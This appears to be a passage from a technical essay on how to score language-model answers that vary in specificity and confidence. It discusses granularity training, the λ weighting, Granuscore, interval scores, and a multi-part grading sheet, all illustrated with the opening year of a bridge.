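These experiments used older models, but later work has found the same gap. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked models for the birth and death dates of prominent people. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, was right 38% of the time. When a program cut the same answers down to the year, 75% were right. This is cleaner evidence than DRAG's, because the program added no new guesses.

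They also trained models to choose the level themselves. For each training question, they drew 20 samples and found the most specific value that at least 16 shared, which for the bridge would usually be "the 1930s". The model then learned to give that value directly, or "I don't know" if the samples shared nothing. The table shows scores on the date questions. A correct answer earns up to 100 points depending on how narrow it is, a wrong one loses 100, and no answer earns 0. The fixed level was chosen after the test because it scored best.

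| Model | Ordinary | DRAG | Cut to a fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −74 | −36 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −24 | −33 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 36 | 29 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3 | 20 | 30 | 16 |

DRAG helped three of the four models here and hurt Ministral. Training did best or tied for best on the three smaller models, though Qwen's lead over DRAG could easily be due to chance. For Gemma, cutting every date to the year worked better than either DRAG or training. Training can also preserve an error the model makes consistently. All 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, and the trained model repeated it, but he was born in 1893.

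In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) used specificity levels to set a training reward. A correct answer at level i received 1/√i, abstaining received 0 and an error received −1. A correct level-2 answer therefore received 0.71, about the same as with λ = 0.35 in the original formula. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GRANOLA questions rose from 61.1% to 74.8%, and its informativeness rose from 53.4% to 64.2%.

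### How λ sets the best answer

Suppose the key for the bridge has three levels: the exact year, "the early 1930s" and "the twentieth century". If the sample shares are the true odds, "1931" has an expected informativeness of 0.42 at any λ. "The early 1930s" has 0.92 × exp(−λ), which is higher as long as

λ < ln(0.92 / 0.42) ≈ 0.78

| λ | 1931 | The early 1930s | The twentieth century | Best answer |
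|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.90 | The twentieth century |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.55 | The early 1930s |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.25 | The early 1930s |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1931 |

The evaluator's choice of λ decides how cautious a model should be. When the choice is between levels 1 and 2, the exact answer is better only if its probability, divided by that of the broad answer, exceeds exp(−λ). At λ = 0.3 this threshold is 74%. The ratio for the bridge is 46%, so the broad answer is better. Two evaluators who use the same answer key but different values of λ can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

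The number of levels also affects which answer is best. If someone inserts "the 1930s" between the second and third levels, "the twentieth century" drops to level 4 and is the best answer only when λ is below 0.04, instead of 0.08, even though nothing about the bridge or the reader has changed.

### Taking the credit from the reader's purpose

An evaluator could set λ by asking users to choose between a broad answer that is certainly right and an exact one that may be wrong. If users have no preference when the exact answer has a 60% chance of being right, the broad answer should get 60% credit, so λ is about 0.5.

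A single λ can still fail badly. The historian searching the archive opens one volume if she has the exact year, an average of three if she knows only that it is one of five, and an average of 50.5 if it could be any year of the century. "The early 1930s" therefore saves her 96% as much work as the exact year, which gives λ = 0.04. But with that λ, "the twentieth century" gets 92% credit and becomes the best answer, although it saves her no work. Working out the credit for each answer separately is safer.

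The answer "the early 1930s" should count as fully informative for someone who only needs to know whether the bridge is older than the Second World War. For the mason, it may be useless, and errors need a heavy penalty.

When the purpose is unknown, Ellinger and Groh's scoring offers a reasonable default. It gives credit for how far a correct answer narrows the possibilities:

credit = log(starting range / range left open) / log(starting range / finest range)

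They start from a range of 1,000 years and treat a day as the finest range, so an answer correct to the year earns 0.54 and one correct to the decade earns 0.36. If a question asks for a year within a known century, the starting range would be 100 years and the finest would be one year. The table uses these ranges for the bridge and takes "the early 1930s" to mean 1930 to 1934.

| Reply | Years left open | Credit if right | Expected score, errors earn 0 | Expected score, errors lose 1 |
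|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| 1931 or 1932 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 1931, 1932 or 1934 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| The early 1930s | 5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| The twentieth century | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This rule doesn't depend on how many levels the key has, and it scores lists on the same scale as broad answers. Its weakness is that a wider starting range raises the credit for every broad answer.

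### Measuring specificity without a key

Counting years is easier than measuring how much broader "a Scottish novelist" is than a name. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, May 2026) presents a measure of specificity that needs only the text of the answer. A language model places each phrase in a mathematical space where general concepts lie near the center and specific ones farther out. It learned this arrangement from WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that a dog is a kind of animal. A second program combines the phrase's distance from the center with its similarity to 999 fixed reference items to produce a score from 0 to 100, where lower means more specific. A sentence gets the average score of its phrases. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

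On GRANOLA answers held out from training, Granuscore correctly ranked 89.0% of pairs by specificity when both answers were to the same question, and 83.8% when the pairs came from anywhere in the set. Ranking by word count did no better than chance. But a language model wrote the answers at these levels of specificity, and Granuscore was trained on others like them.

Human judgments of real replies are a harder test for Granuscore. Ellinger and Groh had two people compare 200 pairs of answers and settle their disagreements. On the 162 pairs that could be ordered, Granuscore agreed with their judgments at 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word count scored higher, at 0.38, and the two combined reached 0.48. GPT-6 Luna, given the same instructions as the people, reached 0.57. Granuscore alone therefore seems too weak to grade individual replies.

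The measure may be more useful for comparing large groups of answers. Ellinger and colleagues applied it to six open models (counting one model's reasoning mode separately) on 16,689 questions from four datasets. Lower scores mean more specific answers. The reference answers averaged 59 when the models were right and 46 when they were wrong, so the models failed more often when the reference answer was more specific. The models' own wrong answers were also slightly more specific than their right ones, averaging 66 compared with 70.

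The difference in specificity between a reply and its reference answer predicted failure only modestly. It separated failures from successes 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this modest link may partly reflect the grading. The grader used the SimpleQA prompt, which has one reference answer per question, so it could mark a true reply as a failure for being too broad.

None of the 16 question types in the GRANOLA set asks for a date, so Granuscore has no training on dates. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and for those it makes more sense to score a response by how many days or years it leaves possible.

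Ordinary similarity scores are a poor way to tell broad but correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues tried one called BLEURT, which gave the broad answers an average of 0.28 and the wrong ones 0.26.

### Ranges for numbers and dates

When an answer is a number or a date, the evaluator can ask for a range and a confidence level. Counting only how often the ranges contain the truth would reward enormous ranges. The *interval score*, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, charges for width as well:

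score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

Here α is 1 minus the stated confidence, and lower scores are better. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasting, calls the two parts penalties for "cowardice" and "recklessness". *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) also scores models' ranges this way.

For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each year by which the true date falls outside the range adds 10 points. If a model answers "1931 to 1934" and the bridge opened in 1932, the score is 3. If it opened in 1958, the score is 3 + 10 × 24 = 243. The table gives the expected scores.

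| Range | 80% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 only | 28.6 | 57.2 |
| 1931 to 1932 | 23.8 | 46.6 |
| 1931 to 1934 | 22.2 | 41.4 |
| 1931 to 1958 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

The best 90% range is surprisingly wide, given that "1931 to 1934" already covers 92 of the samples. The formula rewards a range that leaves at most 5% of the probability on each side, and here 8% lies above 1934. An evaluator should explain this rule in the prompt, since "90% sure" doesn't normally imply a limit on each side.

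The score also penalizes a miss of 20 years much more than a miss of two. This suits estimates of a bridge's length or cost. But any wrong year ruins the mason's plaque, so a score based on distance would be a poor measure of the replies he gets.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models to answer 1,000 forecasting questions with ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The models could search news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the true value, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%. The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were worse, but the ranges were still too narrow. The paper computed its score on logarithms to keep large quantities from dominating the average. That would be a mistake for calendar years, because the logarithms of 1931 and 1958 are almost equal.

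### Cases that levels handle badly

Graders disagree about answers that are more specific than the key, such as "14 May 1931" when the key is 1931. Ellinger and Groh mark them wrong because they can't verify the extra detail. Jackson and colleagues mark a similar answer, "28.1 million" for 28, partly correct. Haas and colleagues ignore extra detail unless it contradicts the key. It seems fairest to mark the year right and record the day as unchecked, so that the score is the same whether the model knew the day or invented it.

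A broader answer doesn't always contain the narrower one. "The winter of 1931–32" is shorter than a year but overlaps two, so it doesn't fit into a sequence of years and decades. "Early" has no agreed length. Ellinger and Groh define it as a third of a decade, which would end in 1933 and exclude 1934. By that definition, "the early 1930s" covers only 82 of the samples. A phrase's level of specificity can also vary between questions. In the GRANOLA set, "England" appears 487 times, at levels from the most specific to the broadest.

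To see how well trivially true answers would do, Ellinger and Groh compared models' replies with generic ones such as "an author". They preferred right answers to wrong ones and, when both were right, the more specific one. The generic replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. A useful check from Yona and colleagues is to hide the name in the question and see whether someone could still give the answer. "Earth" fails this check for any question about where a person was born, and "the twentieth century" would probably fail it for many questions about when a bridge opened.

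Graders that expect one answer handle lists badly. Ellinger and Groh's date parser can't evaluate conflicting alternatives, so "1931 or 1932" seems to score −1, the same as a wrong answer. Yona and colleagues' matching counts shared words and can be too lenient. In one of their examples, it accepts "London" for "London Borough of Sutton", an overlap of 0.40. "1931 or 1932" has an overlap of 0.50 with "1931", so it could earn full credit as an exact answer.

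A list and a broad answer can also cover the same samples, as "1931, 1932 or 1934" and "the early 1930s" do. When both are right, the list should get more credit because it leaves fewer possible years, but only the broad answer would be right if the year were 1933.

### A grading sheet

Many of these disputes arise because one grade has to cover several properties of a reply. An evaluator can record them separately.

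- *Correctness*: whether the date in the key is among those the reply allows. The grade is right, wrong or no answer, and any detail finer than the key counts as unchecked.
- *Specificity*: how many years the reply leaves open. For names and places, a judge can compare the reply with the generic answer that the question would get with its subject hidden.
- *Expressed confidence*: how sure the wording sounds, compared with the share of the model's samples that fit the reply.

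The table applies the sheet to five replies about the bridge and shows whether each reply would be correct for each of two possible opening years. It uses Duan and colleagues' figure of 63% for "I think" and treats unhedged replies as sounding completely sure.

| Reply | If it opened in 1931 | If it opened in 1932 | Years left open | Confidence expressed | Samples that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
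| "It opened in 1931" | Right | Wrong | 1 | 100% | 42% |
| "I think it opened in 1931" | Right | Wrong | 1 | 63% | 42% |
| "It opened in 1931 or 1932" | Right | Right | 2 | 100% | 82% |
| "It opened in the early 1930s" | Right | Right | 5 | 100% | 92% |
| "I don't know" | No answer | No answer | 100 | None | n/a |

On this sheet the first two replies differ only in expressed confidence, a difference that a single grade would hide.

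For a whole benchmark, the evaluator can report the share of right answers, the typical number of years left open and the average gap in confidence. A model that answered "the twentieth century" to everything would get nearly every answer right, but it would typically leave 100 years open. If a leaderboard needs a single ranking, its designers can weight the three measures for a stated use, such as archive searches or engraving, and publish the weights. Someone with a different use can then change the weights and rerank the models without rerunning the test.
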